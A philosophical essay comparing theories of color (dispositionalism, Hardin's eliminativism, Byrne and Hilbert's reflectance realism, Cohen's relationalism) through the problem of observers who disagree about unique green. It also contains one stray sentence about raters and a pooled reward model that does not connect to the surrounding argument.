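An example from taste shows what can happen if the majority decides. Scienceline's *Bitter is better* (2013) describes how, in 1931, Arthur Fox, a chemist at DuPont, was pouring a white powder when some of it got into the air. His colleague C. R. Noller complained of a bitter taste, but Fox tasted nothing. Both men then licked the powder. Fox still found it tasteless, while Noller found it even more bitter.

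The powder was phenylthiocarbamide, or PTC. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that, judged by their response to PTC or a similar compound, about a third of people in Western populations are supertasters, a third are medium tasters and a third are nontasters. Philosophers often call PTC "phenol", after an argument by Jonathan Bennett, although chemists use that name for a different substance. In Bennett's argument, phenol tastes bitter to about 70 percent of people and has no taste for the rest.

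If "normal" means belonging to the majority, phenol is bitter. Now suppose that the tasters have no children, or that surgeons alter their tongues, until everyone finds phenol tasteless, as Fox does. Phenol is then disposed to be tasteless to normal people in normal conditions. According to the corresponding formula for taste, it has stopped being bitter, though its molecules have not changed. Similarly, a girl can stop being the tallest in her class without shrinking if a taller girl joins.

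Many people will accept this result for bitterness, but it is harder to accept for color. People's unique green shifts as they get older, so if the average person determines which chips are unique green, a chip could stop being unique green because the population aged, even though the chip itself had not changed.

A dispositionalist can prevent such changes by defining taste by how things taste to people as they actually are now. Phenol would then stay bitter whatever happened to later generations. But later generations could adopt the same rule for themselves and say that phenol had always been tasteless. The earlier and later generations wouldn't contradict each other, because each would be talking about how phenol tastes to people like themselves. This makes taste relative to a population. It also doesn't settle the disagreement between Fox and Noller, who lived at the same time.

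According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edward Averill raises a related problem for color. Human eyes could change so that some yellow things looked red while others still looked yellow, though none of them had changed physically. People couldn't solve this by swapping color words, because things they used to call yellow would now look different from one another. Averill concludes that "yellow" is a relational term, and that a full statement of an object's color would specify a population and an environment.

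It would be easier to specify a population for phenol-thio-urea (PTC) than for unique green. Variants of a single taste receptor gene explain why some people can't taste PTC, and most people fall near one end of the range of sensitivity or the other. "Bitter to tasters" therefore picks out a fairly clear group. Differences in hue perception have several separate sources, so there is unlikely to be an equally simple way to group people by which green they see as pure.

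### Hardin's conclusion

C. L. Hardin concluded in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) that physical objects have no colors at all. He starts from the fact that the same object looks different to different observers and in different conditions. If the object has one real color, some of these observers and conditions must reveal it better than others. Hardin thinks there is no principled way to choose them, because any choice depends either on convention or on assuming that we already know the object's real color. So nothing makes any of these appearances the correct one, and objects have no colors but cause various experiences of color.

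Choosing the viewing conditions is as difficult as choosing the observers. Byrne (2002), in *Tye on Color and the Explanatory Gap*, discusses several of Hardin's examples. Metamers that match in one light can look different in another, so we would have to know which light is the right one to say whether they really have the same color. An object's surroundings matter too, since a bluish-green patch looks bluer on a green background. Removing the surroundings and viewing each color alone would eliminate black and brown, which appear only when there is something lighter nearby.

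Hardin also demands an independent test of whose color experience is correct. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and anyone can check them with a ruler. There seems to be no comparable check for color. Bennett's defense of Locke suggests why. Length has many effects besides how it looks, so we can use some of them to correct our eyes. If color has hardly any other effects, we have little else to consult when two people's experiences conflict. The same lack of other effects makes it plausible to define color by how things look.

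A reflectance meter can show which wavelengths the chip reflects, but Brit and Mitt could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the chip is unique green. The meter would settle their disagreement only if we already knew which reflectances are unique green. Hardin has another objection to identifying colors with reflectances, based on the structure of the hues.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galileo and Newton held a version of eliminativism, as do many modern color scientists, including Kuehni. Eliminativists hold that nothing is colored, and they explain why people can still use color words so successfully by saying that the errors are systematic. Tomatoes regularly produce one illusion and bananas another, so we can pick out ripe fruit whether or not the colors are real. Mirrors are useful in a similar way, although the things we see in them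 aren't where they appear to be.

### Replies to Hardin

Byrne rejects the demand for an independent test. He imagines intelligent thermometers, calibrated slightly differently, that have no other way to measure temperature. Their readings are 69, 70 and 71 degrees Fahrenheit. Some of them are still right and others are wrong. They can be justified in believing that the temperature is about 70 degrees, though perhaps not that it is exactly 70.

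The example shows that a fact can exist even when nobody can test for it. It doesn't show that there is such a fact about unique green, because we know independently that the air has a temperature, whereas Hardin denies that the chip has a color. Dispositionalists can't give this reply either, because if being unique green just is looking unique green to normal observers, it can't be a hidden fact about which normal observers are mistaken. Byrne doesn't think that color depends on perceivers, so he can say that Brit or Mitt is wrong.

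Dispositionalists can reply instead that "normal" is vague, like many useful words. A cutoff of 2,000 hairs for baldness would be arbitrary, but some people are bald by any sensible cutoff. Similarly, a ripe tomato is red on any sensible choice of normal observers, so differences between observers over borderline shades are no reason to deny that anything is red.

This is a good defense of red, but it gives odd results for unique green. Suppose every sensible choice selects one observer, or several who see almost exactly alike. On each choice, some chip in a large box is unique green, but different choices pick out different chips. It would then be true that the box contains a unique green chip, although no particular chip would definitely be unique green. Some philosophers accept similar results for other vague words, such as "bald". They think it is true that some exact number of hairs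 is the highest a bald person can have, but that no particular number is definitely the one.

Choosing a standard by convention need not make a property unreal either. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. Chemists chose a standard pressure for stating boiling points and could have chosen a different one, but water really does boil at about 100 degrees Celsius at the pressure they chose. The chip's disposition to look unique green to Brit would likewise be real whether we chose her or Mitt as the standard observer for green. Our choice would only determine which disposition we called "unique green."

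Hardin is therefore wrong if he infers directly from the arbitrariness of every choice that objects have no colors. He also needs the premise that an object's color must be a single property that doesn't depend on anyone's choice. Many people probably think of color this way, and the boiling point analogy won't satisfy them, because they wanted to know what color the chip is and learn only that it has one disposition toward Brit and another toward Mitt.

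Johnston replies that a property can deserve to be called a color without fitting everything we believe about colors. Using canary yellow as his example, he lists five central beliefs: (1) some of the things we take as standard examples of canary yellow are that color; (2) their being that color sometimes explains why we see it; (3) the color has its own place among the other shades; (4) we can know by looking that something has it; and (5) an ordinary experience of the color fully reveals its nature. Johnston argues that nothing satisfies all five, but that dispositions satisfy the first four, which is enough for them to deserve to be called colors.

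The fifth belief is a weak basis for eliminativism because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it seems more like a philosopher's idea than something ordinary people believe. But Johnston's compromise doesn't solve the problem of variation. Canary yellow is a fairly exact shade, and two normal observers could disagree about which canaries have it. Johnston can explain why a disposition might count as a color, but he still has to say whose responses define that disposition.

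The disagreement between dispositionalists and eliminativists is also partly about words. Hardin can accept that tomatoes have a power to look red, and Johnston can accept that redness as we naively imagine it isn't in the tomato. The views are so close that some philosophers cite Locke as a founder of dispositionalism, while others think he denied that objects have colors in the ordinary sense. But Hardin and Johnston disagree about whether it is a mistake to say that a tomato is red.

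Cohen would accept eliminativism only if every other theory failed. In *The Red and the Real*, Cohen (2009) argues that any theory has to account for the fact that things appear colored, and that a particularly simple explanation is that they are colored. He admits that people find it less baffling to hear that nothing is red than that there are no tables. The simple explanation is also less persuasive than it seems, since an eliminativist can explain the appearances by reflectances, cones and brains without mentioning redness. Cohen's stronger point is that Hardin assumes we have to choose between observers. If we let the chip be unique green for Brit and yellowish green for Mitt, we don't need a normal observer to decide between them.

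## Byrne and Hilbert: colors as reflectances, with some viewers wrong

Byrne and Hilbert think that colors are types of reflectance. Dispositionalists need a normal observer because they define colors by how things look, but Byrne and Hilbert's definition doesn't involve observers. On their view, the chip has its exact shade no matter who looks at it, and anyone who sees a different shade is mistaken. In *Color realism and color science* (2003), they say that this is probably a minority opinion among color scientists, whose textbooks often describe color as something in the mind.

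If you carry a tomato from a sunny garden into a kitchen lit by an incandescent lamp, the light it reflects to your eye changes a lot, but the tomato looks much the same color. If our eyes usually get colors right, its color must be something that stays the same when the light changes, as its reflectance does. Byrne and Hilbert (2019), in *Objectivist Reductionism*, add an argument from other animals. Camouflage would be pointless if predators couldn't detect colors, and the eyes of many species are well suited to detecting how objects alter light, so the natural hypothesis is that colors are ways of altering light.

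They also ask why a theory of color should mention perceivers at all. Green things are disposed to look green, but square things are also disposed to look square, and hardly anyone concludes that squareness is a disposition to look square. Bennett could answer that a thing's shape has many effects besides how it looks, while its color has few. That difference is real, but it may show only that colors are unimportant except to creatures that see them.

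The theory also gives realists a reply to eliminativists, who say that reflectances, cones and brains can explain our experiences without mentioning redness. If redness is a type of reflectance, the explanation already includes it.

### Many reflectances, one color

Metamers can match even when their reflectances are very different. Suppose two surfaces look the same shade of magenta in daylight, although one reflects 70 percent of the light around 500 nanometers and the other reflects none. If both really are that shade, the shade can't be identical to either surface's reflectance.

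Byrne and Hilbert therefore identify each color with a type of reflectance, which amounts to a large set of reflectance curves. They would have to do this even without metamers, since two purple things usually have different reflectances. Purple is a very broad set, and an exact shade of purple is a narrower set within it that still contains many curves. To cover lamps and stained glass, they also count the light that a thing emits or lets through.

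The curves in one of these sets can differ greatly, and no physicist would have thought of grouping them without knowing about human eyes. Byrne and Hilbert accept this but deny that it makes the sets depend on us. Rubies would have had the same type of reflectance even if humans had never evolved. They later compare color to cragginess, which is presumably some property of a mountain's shape. Cragginess interests mainly hikers and climbers, and no one can define it in geometrical terms, but a mountain would be just as craggy if nobody ever climbed it.

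The color scientist Michael Brill raises a harder problem in a commentary on their article. If a shade is the set of reflectances that match in a particular light, someone has to choose the light, since metamers can stop matching when the light changes. If the set instead includes every reflectance that could match in some light, it is far too large to be one shade.

In *Color realism redux*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) reply that no light is privileged. When two surfaces look exactly the same color, our experience represents them as having the same type of reflectance, but Byrne and Hilbert admit that they can't say which type. So if two surfaces look the same in daylight but different under a lamp, they might be the same shade, in which case we misperceive at least one of them under the lamp. Or they might be different shades that look the same in daylight. The theory implies that one of these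 is true but gives no way to find out which.

### Mixed and unmixed hues

Hardin argues from the structure of the hues that reflectances are the wrong sort of thing to be colors. There is an unmixed red, but an unmixed orange seems impossible. Purple is more like blue than like green. If hues are physical properties, he argues, some physical difference must correspond to the difference between unmixed and mixed hues. But the reflectances of purple things aren't mixtures of the reflectances of red things and blue things in any obvious sense. A Martian physicist without color vision could sort reflectances in many ways and never discover that orange is a mixed hue and yellow isn't.

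Byrne and Hilbert reply that our experience of an orange represents the fruit not only as orange but also as having certain proportions of four hue magnitudes, *R*, *Y*, *G* and *B*, which correspond to red, yellow, green and blue. A magnitude is a quantity that things can have more or less of, like length. If you know that a rectangle's height is 25 percent of its height and width combined, you can compare it with other rectangles. Similarly, an experience might represent an orange thing as 60 percent *R* and 40 percent *Y*, and a purple thing as 55 percent *R* and 45 percent *B*. People asked to estimate such percentages find the task natural and give similar answers, though Emery and Webster's review shows that they also differ in lasting ways.

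This explains the facts in Hardin's objection. Anything that looks orange looks as if it has some *R* and some *Y*, so there can't be an unmixed orange. Something can look 100 percent *G*, so there can be an unmixed green. Purple is more like blue than like green because everything that looks purple or blue appears to have some *B*, which many greens lack.

The hue magnitudes must also be physical, or the objection returns. Byrne and Hilbert sketch how they could be. Imagine lighting an object with equal energy at every wavelength, and let *l*, *m* and *s* be the amounts by which the reflected light would stimulate the L, M and S cones. The object has some *R* if *l* is greater than *m*, and some *G* if *m* is greater than *l*. It has some *Y* if *l* + *m* is greater than *s*, and some *B* if it is less. A larger difference means more of the magnitude. If we simply use the differences as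 the values, a reddish object has

*R* = *l* − *m* and *Y* = (*l* + *m*) − *s*

Suppose a tomato gives *l* = 50, *m* = 30 and *s* = 75, in invented units. Then *R* is 20 and *Y* is 5, so the tomato is 80 percent *R* and 20 percent *Y*, a slightly yellowish red. If *s* were 80 instead, *Y* would be zero and the tomato would be unique red.

In *Reflectance physicalism about color*, Jakab finds two faults with this sketch. White and gray surfaces reflect more light in the L and M ranges together than in the S range, so the rule for *Y* would make them yellow. And because people's cones respond differently to the same light, someone has to choose whose cones to use in the calculation. Byrne and Hilbert answer that they did not mean the formulas as definitions. They say an object would have its hue magnitudes even if there were no cones, and that they offered the simple model only to show that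 such magnitudes could be physical.

Byrne and Hilbert later acknowledged that their account of hue magnitudes is controversial, but argued that Hardin's objection is invalid even without it. Peter Parker, a newspaper photographer, is more like Clark Kent, a reporter, than like Bruce Wayne, a billionaire. Yet Spider-Man is no more like Superman, an alien, than like Batman, another man in an animal costume. It doesn't follow that Clark Kent isn't Superman, because the two comparisons concern different kinds of similarity. Likewise, orange can be more like red than like blue in one respect, even if the reflectance corresponding to orange is no more like red's than like blue's in the respects that interest physicists.

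This is a good answer to the claim that no physical property could have the structure of the hues. But physics alone gives no reason to single out these four magnitudes, and Byrne and Hilbert have no formula for them that fits what people see. Any exact formula would also have to put unique green in one place, although people with normal vision differ on where it is.

### At most one viewer is right

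In terms of hue magnitudes, the chip looks 100 percent *G* to Brit and perhaps 90 percent *G* and 10 percent *Y* to Mitt. It can't have both sets of proportions, so at most one viewer sees its exact shade correctly, though both rightly see it as green. If Brit is right about the shade, that is because the chip is unique green and looks unique green to her. Cohen objects that this doesn't explain why she rather than Mitt is right.

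People's choices of unique green vary so much that most people must be wrong about the exact shades of most things. Byrne and Hilbert think we should expect this. They imagine an animal that detects a range of similar properties and sometimes mistakes one for another close to it. Two such animals may perceive the same object differently, but if the difference doesn't affect their lives, there will have been little selection pressure to remove the errors. Byrne and Hilbert find it more surprising that eyes can recover colors at all from the light that reaches them.

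Similar errors occur in our perception of space. Some people have aniseikonia, a condition in which one eye's image is larger than the other's. They misjudge whether a surface is facing them squarely or turned slightly to the left or right. Unequal lenses in a pair of glasses can cause the condition, and Byrne and Hilbert cite an estimate that 3 to 5 percent of people have it. Even people with good eyesight make small, regular errors about angles, depending on how the lines are oriented. Nobody infers from these errors that surfaces have no real tilt or that lines don't meet at real angles.

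These examples show that small errors can be widespread even when there is a fact to be wrong about. They are less reassuring about color than they seem, because instruments can reveal errors about tilt, but no one has met Hardin's demand for a similar test of hue.

### Facts that nobody can know

Byrne and Hilbert accept that nobody may ever know which objects are unique green. Brit would ordinarily be entitled to trust her eyes, but not once she learns that people with equally good eyes disagree. She can't yet use a reflectance meter to find out, because no theory of how experiences represent properties is detailed enough to identify exactly which type of reflectance her experience represents.

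But they don't think this is a reason to doubt that anything is unique green. They point out that detectives can know that somebody murdered Professor Plum without good evidence against any particular suspect. Cohen replied that detectives have background evidence of a murder, but that we have no comparable evidence that anything is unique green. Byrne and Hilbert answer with a long row of green chips that runs from bluish green on the left to yellowish green on the right, each chip a little less bluish or more yellowish than the one before. The finer the steps, the more likely it is that some chip is neither bluish nor yellowish.

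The argument won't persuade an eliminativist, who denies that the chips at the ends have any color. A relationalist can accept that one chip is unique green for Brit and a different one is unique green for Mitt. But if objects have colors that don't depend on observers, the row of chips is a good reason to believe that some objects are unique green, even if nobody can pick them out.

Hardin calls Byrne and Hilbert's acceptance of unknowable color facts "a damning admission." He compares them to a physicist who believes that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. Even after the Michelson-Morley experiment fails to detect this motion, the physicist insists that it exists but says we can't know how the Earth is moving. Byrne and Hilbert reply that the ether theory predicted a result that the experiment didn't find, whereas no experiment has shown that nothing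 is unique green. They are right about the difference, but the experiments couldn't have counted against their claim, so those results can't support it either.

They also argue that the ignorance is limited. We know that peas are yellowish green, that red cabbages are reddish purple and that lemons are close to unique yellow, but we can't know whether a particular lemon is exactly unique yellow. Some disagreements do involve ordinary color words. For example, Brit and Mitt might argue about whether a greenish-blue tie is blue or green. Jakab reports that critics of the theory have pointed to substantial differences between people over broad categories as well as exact shades.

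Averill uses his example of altered eyes to question whether, on this theory, we know even the broad colors of things. People to whom gold looked red would all agree that it was red, and he sees no principled reason to say that we are right and they are wrong. Byrne and Hilbert treat this as an ordinary skeptical scenario. In their view, we can know that gold is yellow without first proving that imaginary people with different eyes are mistaken. This reply works better for gold than for unique green, because the people who disagree with Brit about unique green actually exist.

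Someone with the same view of AI answers would say that there is a correct score even in the closest cases, where careful raters like Ruth and Omar disagree, but that we may be unable to tell whether a pooled reward model has learned it.

### Jakab on standards of correctness

Jakab thinks the comparison between color and shape fails because the two kinds of experience have different structures. When you see a circle, your experience includes information about its height and width, so if the circle looked twice as tall as it looked wide, your experience would be wrong. But an experience of unique green has no parts that correspond to parts of a reflectance. One person may have it in response to light of 490 nanometers and another in response to 520, and neither experience includes any information about wavelength that could be false.

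Jakab compares a camera and a red light bulb that both signal when a plane lands at an airport. The camera's picture can be wrong about the plane, for example by showing it with the wrong shape. The bulb gives no details about the plane, and a yellow bulb would work just as well. Jakab thinks that experiences of particular hues are like the bulb, so he sees no reason to call one way of matching them to reflectances more correct than another. But he allows that we can be wrong when we compare colors, for example if one of two orange chips looked more like a blue-green chip than like the other orange chip.

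If hues were types of reflectance, there would be a correct way for each reflectance to look. Jakab finds no evidence of such a standard and concludes that the best explanation is that there isn't one, though he recognizes that this doesn't strictly follow. Assuming there is no fact wherever there is no evidence would be verificationism, which Byrne and Hilbert reject. They also have another explanation for the missing evidence, which is that we don't yet have a theory of how experiences represent the world. Without one, we should expect no evidence whether or not there is a standard.

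Temperature is a difficult case for Jakab's argument. A feeling of warmth has no more internal structure than an experience of green, and people differ in how warm things feel to them, but temperature is a real physical property. Jakab raises this case himself and answers that heat also melts and expands things in ways that don't vary between observers. If that is the important difference, the lack of structure in color experience isn't enough to show that there are no correct answers about hue. Bennett and Hardin's older objection is stronger. They argue that colors have too few other effects for us to determine whose experience is right.

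Jakab's criticism therefore weakens the support that Byrne and Hilbert get from shape, but it doesn't refute the theory. For the exact shade of a chip, they have only the argument from the row of chips and their general case that colors are reflectances.

### Cutter on the other theories

In *Unknowable Color Facts*, Cutter defends Byrne and Hilbert by arguing that their rivals have the same problem, since every major theory of color except eliminativism implies that there are unknowable color facts. Eliminativism is the exception because, if nothing is colored, there are no facts about which things are unique green.

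Cutter calls a fact "unknowable" if we couldn't find it out without a major scientific or philosophical breakthrough. Without this qualification, Byrne and Hilbert could say that a perfect theory of representation would one day settle the matter. He also requires that the fact be known as a fact about color. If unique green is a certain type of reflectance, someone could use a meter to find out that the chip has that reflectance, but this doesn't count unless they also know that it makes the chip unique green.

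Cutter first considers theories on which an object is red for someone if it is disposed to give them a certain kind of experience. On these theories, we can't know what color a thing is for someone without knowing about their experiences. Ants and bees respond differently to different wavelengths, but it is unclear whether they experience anything. Insects given morphine behave as if they felt less pain, yet they have nothing like a mammal's neocortex. So, on these theories, we can't tell whether a flower has any color for a bee.

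The same problem arises between people. Suppose Brit and Mitt each choose the chip that looks unique green to them. On these theories, Brit's chip is exactly the same color for her as Mitt's is for him only if their experiences are exactly alike. Their using the same words doesn't prove that the experiences are exactly alike, because the underlying brain states may differ in their causes, in the memories they trigger and in how they help each person recognize things. Nobody knows which of these differences affect what an experience is like. A theorist could instead define the colors by what a person's visual system represents, but would then need the theory of representation that Byrne and Hilbert lack.

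Cutter also considers theories on which an object has several perceiver-independent colors. Byrne and Hilbert tentatively suggested one in 1997, before they decided that at most one viewer is right. The set of reflectances for unique green might overlap with the set for yellowish green, and a chip in the overlap would be both. Brit and Mitt could then both be right. But we would have no way to tell how far the set for unique green extends. It might even include the reflectances of things that look unique yellow to everybody. We couldn't rule this out by saying that nothing can be both unique yellow and unique green, because the theory already rejects a very similar principle.

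If Cutter is right, only an eliminativist can reject Byrne and Hilbert's theory simply because it implies that some color facts are unknowable. But the theories don't leave us equally ignorant. If colors are relative to perceivers, Brit can usually tell what color the chip is for her by looking at it, but she can't know whether Mitt's experiences match hers. In Byrne and Hilbert's theory, she can't know the exact shade of the chip in front of her.

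Cutter considers the related complaint that we expect to be ignorant about other minds but not about the surface of a chip. He replies that the two kinds of ignorance have similar causes. A complete physical description of a brain doesn't logically settle what its owner experiences, and he thinks that a complete physical description of a chip doesn't logically settle its color. This may explain why exact shades are hard to know, but it doesn't make our ignorance about colors only as extensive as our ignorance about minds. Someone who accepts not knowing what bees see may still object to a theory on which nobody can know the exact color of a chip on the table.

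## Cohen: colors as relations to viewers and circumstances

Cohen thinks Brit and Mitt are both right about the chip. It is unique green for her and yellowish green for him, just as one woman can be Brit's sister without being Mitt's. Cohen gives the fullest defense of this view in *The Red and the Real*. His main argument starts from the differences that vision scientists have measured.

### The argument from variation

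Cohen argues in four steps:

1. One colored thing looks different to different viewers, or to one viewer in different circumstances, and experiments can detect the differences.
2. There is no good independent reason to think that only one of these ways of seeing it is correct.
3. Without such a reason, it is better to accept them all than to pick one arbitrarily.
4. The best way to accept them all is to treat colors as relations between objects, viewers and circumstances.

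Cohen applies the argument to a 505-nanometer light that looks pure green to one person and bluish green to another, although both have normal color vision. Favoring one perception would be arbitrary unless something justified the choice, and he has rejected the usual ways of defining a normal observer. He thinks rejecting both perceptions would be needlessly skeptical, because he regards eliminativism as a last resort, so he concludes that both are right.

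Colors still exclude one another on this view, as long as the viewer and the circumstances stay the same. Nothing can be both pure green and bluish green for one person in one set of circumstances, but the light can be pure green for the first person and bluish green for the second.

Cohen applies the same argument to differences between species and between circumstances. Pigeons have at least four channels for color where people have three, so some surfaces that match for us don't match for a pigeon. A gray square looks darker on a light background than on a dark one. He thinks these cases strengthen one another, because anyone who rejects relationalism has to treat one species, one person and one background as the standard, with no good reason for any of the choices. Byrne and Hilbert set the animal cases aside because they think differences between species raise separate issues.

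Someone could accept the first three steps of the argument without becoming a relationalist, and Cohen doesn't present it as a proof. Both people could also be right if the light had several colors regardless of who looks at it, as Byrne and Hilbert once suggested. The philosopher Mark Kalderon defends a view of this kind, on which each person's visual system picks out only one of the colors. Kalderon has to explain why pure green and bluish green seem incompatible. Cohen suggests on his behalf that no normal visual system can see both in the same place at the same time.

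### What could make one viewer right?

The argument depends most on the claim that nothing singles out one viewer as correct. Cohen is asking what would make Brit or Mitt right, not how anyone could find out which of them is.

Byrne and Hilbert think there is nothing to explain beyond the fact that the chip is unique green and looks unique green to Brit but not to Mitt. Cohen replies that this only says what it means for a perceiver to be right, when he had asked why Brit meets that condition and Mitt doesn't.

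If two people guess that a jar holds 212 and 215 coins, and it holds 212, the first is right, and it would be strange to demand a further reason why. Byrne and Hilbert's answer is just as good if the chip has an exact shade that doesn't depend on viewers, but Cohen doubts that it does. The comparison is also imperfect because we can say what it is for a jar to hold 212 coins without mentioning either guess, while nobody can yet say which type of reflectance is unique green without relying on how things look to somebody. Byrne and Hilbert's view is therefore consistent but incomplete. Their answer gives relationalists no reason to change their minds, but Cohen's question doesn't refute Byrne and Hilbert either.

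Cohen says that philosophers have tried for several hundred years to find a fact that makes one way of seeing a color correct, and he takes their failure as positive evidence that there isn't one. Byrne and Hilbert object that he discusses only attempts to define a normal perceiver. Their own theory doesn't mention normal perceivers, so the failure of these definitions is no evidence against it.

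Alex Byrne and Michael Tye have suggested that a better understanding of how color vision evolved might help. Cohen answers that human eyes evolved under many kinds of light, against many backgrounds and at many distances. Even a complete history of the eye probably wouldn't give us a reason to favor one of these conditions over the others.

He also compares two kinds of disagreement. When thermometers like Byrne's give different readings, we assume there is one temperature and some thermometers are slightly off. But if Pam finds a joke funny and Sam doesn't, few people would insist that one of them has misperceived how funny it is. We would say it is funny to Pam and not to Sam. So we can't tell from disagreement alone whether anyone is wrong.

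Cohen thinks color is more like the joke. If a good instrument disagreed with our feelings about the temperature, we would trust the instrument. But if a scientist's "redness detector" responded to something that kept looking green, we would say it had detected the wrong property. He and Shaun Nichols also asked undergraduates about cases in which two species perceive an object differently. The students were more likely to think one side was right when the disagreement was about shape than when it was about color.

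This is evidence about how people think of color, and Byrne and Hilbert can say that people are wrong about what color is. The students judged disagreements between species, and they might answer differently about two people looking at the same chip. The detector example is about something that looks plainly green, so we can't use it to decide what to say when people with normal vision disagree about a shade.

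### Red for a viewer in a circumstance

Cohen describes colors with the phrase "red for *S* in *C*", where *S* is a viewer and *C* is a set of circumstances. His definition amounts to this:

*x* is red for a viewer *S* in circumstances *C* if and only if *x* has some property that disposes it to look red to *S* in *C*.

He calls being red for *S* in *C* a functional role, which is a job that different things can do. A can opener, for example, may be steel or gold as long as it opens cans. Similarly, the skin of a banana and a glass of beer can be the same yellow for Brit, although light bounces off one and passes through the other. Each only needs some property that makes it look that yellow to her. Metamers aren't a problem for this view either, because two surfaces with different reflectances can do the same job.

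The definition is very close to the dispositionalist's formula but replaces the normal observer with a particular viewer. It doesn't make colors private or imaginary. A chip that nobody is looking at keeps its color for Brit, like the tomato in the closed refrigerator.

Frank Jackson agrees with McLaughlin that a color is whatever property does the job, such as a type of reflectance. On their view, Brit and Mitt can still both be right, but the color itself is not a relation to anyone. Cohen has two main objections. First, red things differ so much physically that the job may be all they have in common, and Jackson and McLaughlin don't count the job as part of what redness is. Second, orange is necessarily more like red than like green. If orange were a reflectance, this similarity would depend on the eyes that creatures happen to have, so it could have been otherwise.

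A relationalist also has to accept that an ordinary chip has infinitely many colors, one for each possible combination of viewer and circumstances. Cohen thinks this is harmless. Your hand has fewer than seven fingers, fewer than eight, and so on without end, and nobody thinks this makes hands complicated. Extra relations to other things don't make an object more complex the way extra ingredients would.

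### Fine-grained and coarse-grained colors

The name "Brit" is too imprecise a value for *S*. If she stares at something red for a minute, her eyes adapt and the chip looks different to her afterward, even under the same lamp. *S* therefore has to specify the state of her visual system, including her lenses, her cones and how far her eyes have adapted. *C* has to specify the lamp, the background, the distance and the angle. Cohen's rule is that a factor belongs in the specification if changing it alone can change the color that something appears to have. A fine-grained color is a color relative to one exact combination of visual system and circumstances.

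People who say "this lemon is yellow" don't specify a viewer or circumstances. Cohen points out that we leave things out of other sentences too. A driver who says her car was going 60 miles an hour means relative to the road, although she doesn't say so. But listeners can easily supply the road, whereas they don't know how much the speaker's eyes had adapted.

He therefore thinks that ordinary color words usually stand for coarse-grained colors. In a given conversation, "yellow" means yellow for the perceivers and in the circumstances that are relevant to that conversation. These will usually be people with ordinary color vision in something like daylight. A speaker can also be more specific and say that a flower is yellow for a pigeon, or that a shirt is yellow in the store but not at home. The boundaries are vague, and Cohen admits that they depend on what speakers care about and are not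 fixed by nature.

Some people with unusual vision seem to use color words by the majority's standard. Cohen cites a conversation, reported by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, with a man who saw no colors. The man said that pale green might look the same to him as yellow, so he understood that yellow and green bananas differ in a way he couldn't see. This fits the idea that "yellow" refers to how things look to typical viewers. It fits Byrne and Hilbert's theory equally well, since they would say the man knew about a property of bananas that his eyes couldn't detect.

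On Cohen's view, people represent color at two levels. The visual system represents fine-grained colors, and our beliefs and words are usually about coarse-grained ones. He needs the coarse-grained colors to explain how people can agree. Suppose Sam and Pam look at a lemon and both say it is yellow. If Sam meant only "yellow for Sam's visual system in Sam's circumstances" and Pam meant the same about herself, they would be talking about different properties. If they both mean the coarse-grained color, they can attribute the same property to the lemon.

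The same goes for disagreement. Someone looking at a raspberry in near darkness says it is gray, and someone looking at it in sunlight says it isn't. If they were talking about fine-grained colors, their statements would conflict no more than "it is raining in Vancouver" conflicts with "it is not raining in San Diego." But if both are talking about how the raspberry looks to ordinary people in ordinary light, one of them is wrong.

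Cohen explains animal behavior in a similar way. Suppose a monkey eats a tasty crimson fruit and then reaches for another like it. The two fruits differ in their fine-grained colors, because the monkey's circumstances have changed, but they share the coarse-grained color of being crimson for this monkey among trees in daylight. Byrne and Hilbert doubt that an animal without language could have beliefs about such a property, since it is unlikely to be thinking about perceivers. Cohen could answer that a belief can depend on something the believer never thinks about, as when a child knows that it is noon without having heard of time zones.

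### Sally's lemon and the rented car

Cohen's *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception* gives two reasons why a theory of color has to allow for mistakes. People correct their own and each other's color judgments, and this seems sensible. Many philosophers also think that a state can't represent the world unless it could misrepresent it. But if people attributed only fine-grained colors, they would hardly ever make mistakes, because a lemon that looks yellow to Sally in certain circumstances is yellow for Sally in those circumstances.

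A few unusual mistakes would still be possible. A drunk man who sees a pink elephant is wrong because there is no elephant. Cohen also imagines a telekinetic ripe tomato that makes people see green by acting on their brains without involving their eyes. He counts this as an error too, because seeing something as green implies that the experience came about in the normal way. But a theory that allowed only errors like these would leave out nearly all the mistakes people actually make.

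Cohen explains ordinary mistakes by combining the two kinds of color. A psychologist shows Sally a lemon after secretly arranging the conditions to change how it looks. The lemon looks yellow to her, and it really is yellow for Sally in those conditions. She assumes that the conditions are ordinary and concludes that the lemon is yellow, meaning yellow for ordinary people in ordinary light. She is wrong, because this lemon is not yellow for them. The psychologist could produce the same mistake by leaving the conditions alone and secretly giving Sally a drug that changes how she sees color.

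Cohen once made this kind of mistake himself. He had parked a rented red Chevrolet in daylight, and at night he searched the parking lot for a red car. The Chevrolet looked gray under the sodium vapor lights, so he kept walking past it. It was gray for him under those lights, but he wrongly thought it was gray in the ordinary sense and therefore couldn't be his car.

This is a natural description of the mistake, but it seems to undercut his argument for relationalism. He argued that nothing makes daylight or any other light the right one for seeing a thing's color. Yet in the parking lot, he treats daylight as the standard and says he went wrong by judging the car's color under the sodium lights. If he can choose a standard without a principled reason, a dispositionalist might ask why other people can't.

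Cohen can reply that the standard determines what "red" refers to, but not which colors the car has. The car has both colors, one for the viewer in daylight and one for the viewer at night, and which one we call its color depends on our interests. This answer is consistent, but dispositionalists can also give it if they choose a normal observer by convention, as chemists chose a standard pressure for boiling points. Both views can explain the mistake about the Chevrolet. Relationalism's main remaining advantage is that it counts Brit's and Mitt's visual experiences as correct, even though ordinary color words don't describe the fine-grained colors they see.

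Cohen's explanation also fits false beliefs better than illusions. He calls Sally's error a perceptual illusion, yet on his account her visual system represented the lemon correctly, and she went wrong only when she formed a belief about it. Suppose the psychologist tells her about the trick. She gives up the belief, but the lemon looks the same as before. Most people would say she is still having an illusion, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal after we measure them. Cohen could say that something in Sally's mind short of a belief still classifies the lemon as yellow in the ordinary sense. He would then have to explain why this classification is not part of how the lemon looks to her.

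### Colors that never come back

Byrne and Hilbert object that, on Cohen's view, fine-grained colors almost never occur twice. Suppose you are looking at a bowl of oranges and bananas, and somebody replaces a banana with an orange. The background is part of the circumstances, so all the other fruit now has different fine-grained colors for you. If you look at a white wall for a few seconds and then back at the bowl, your eyes have adapted and the colors are different again.

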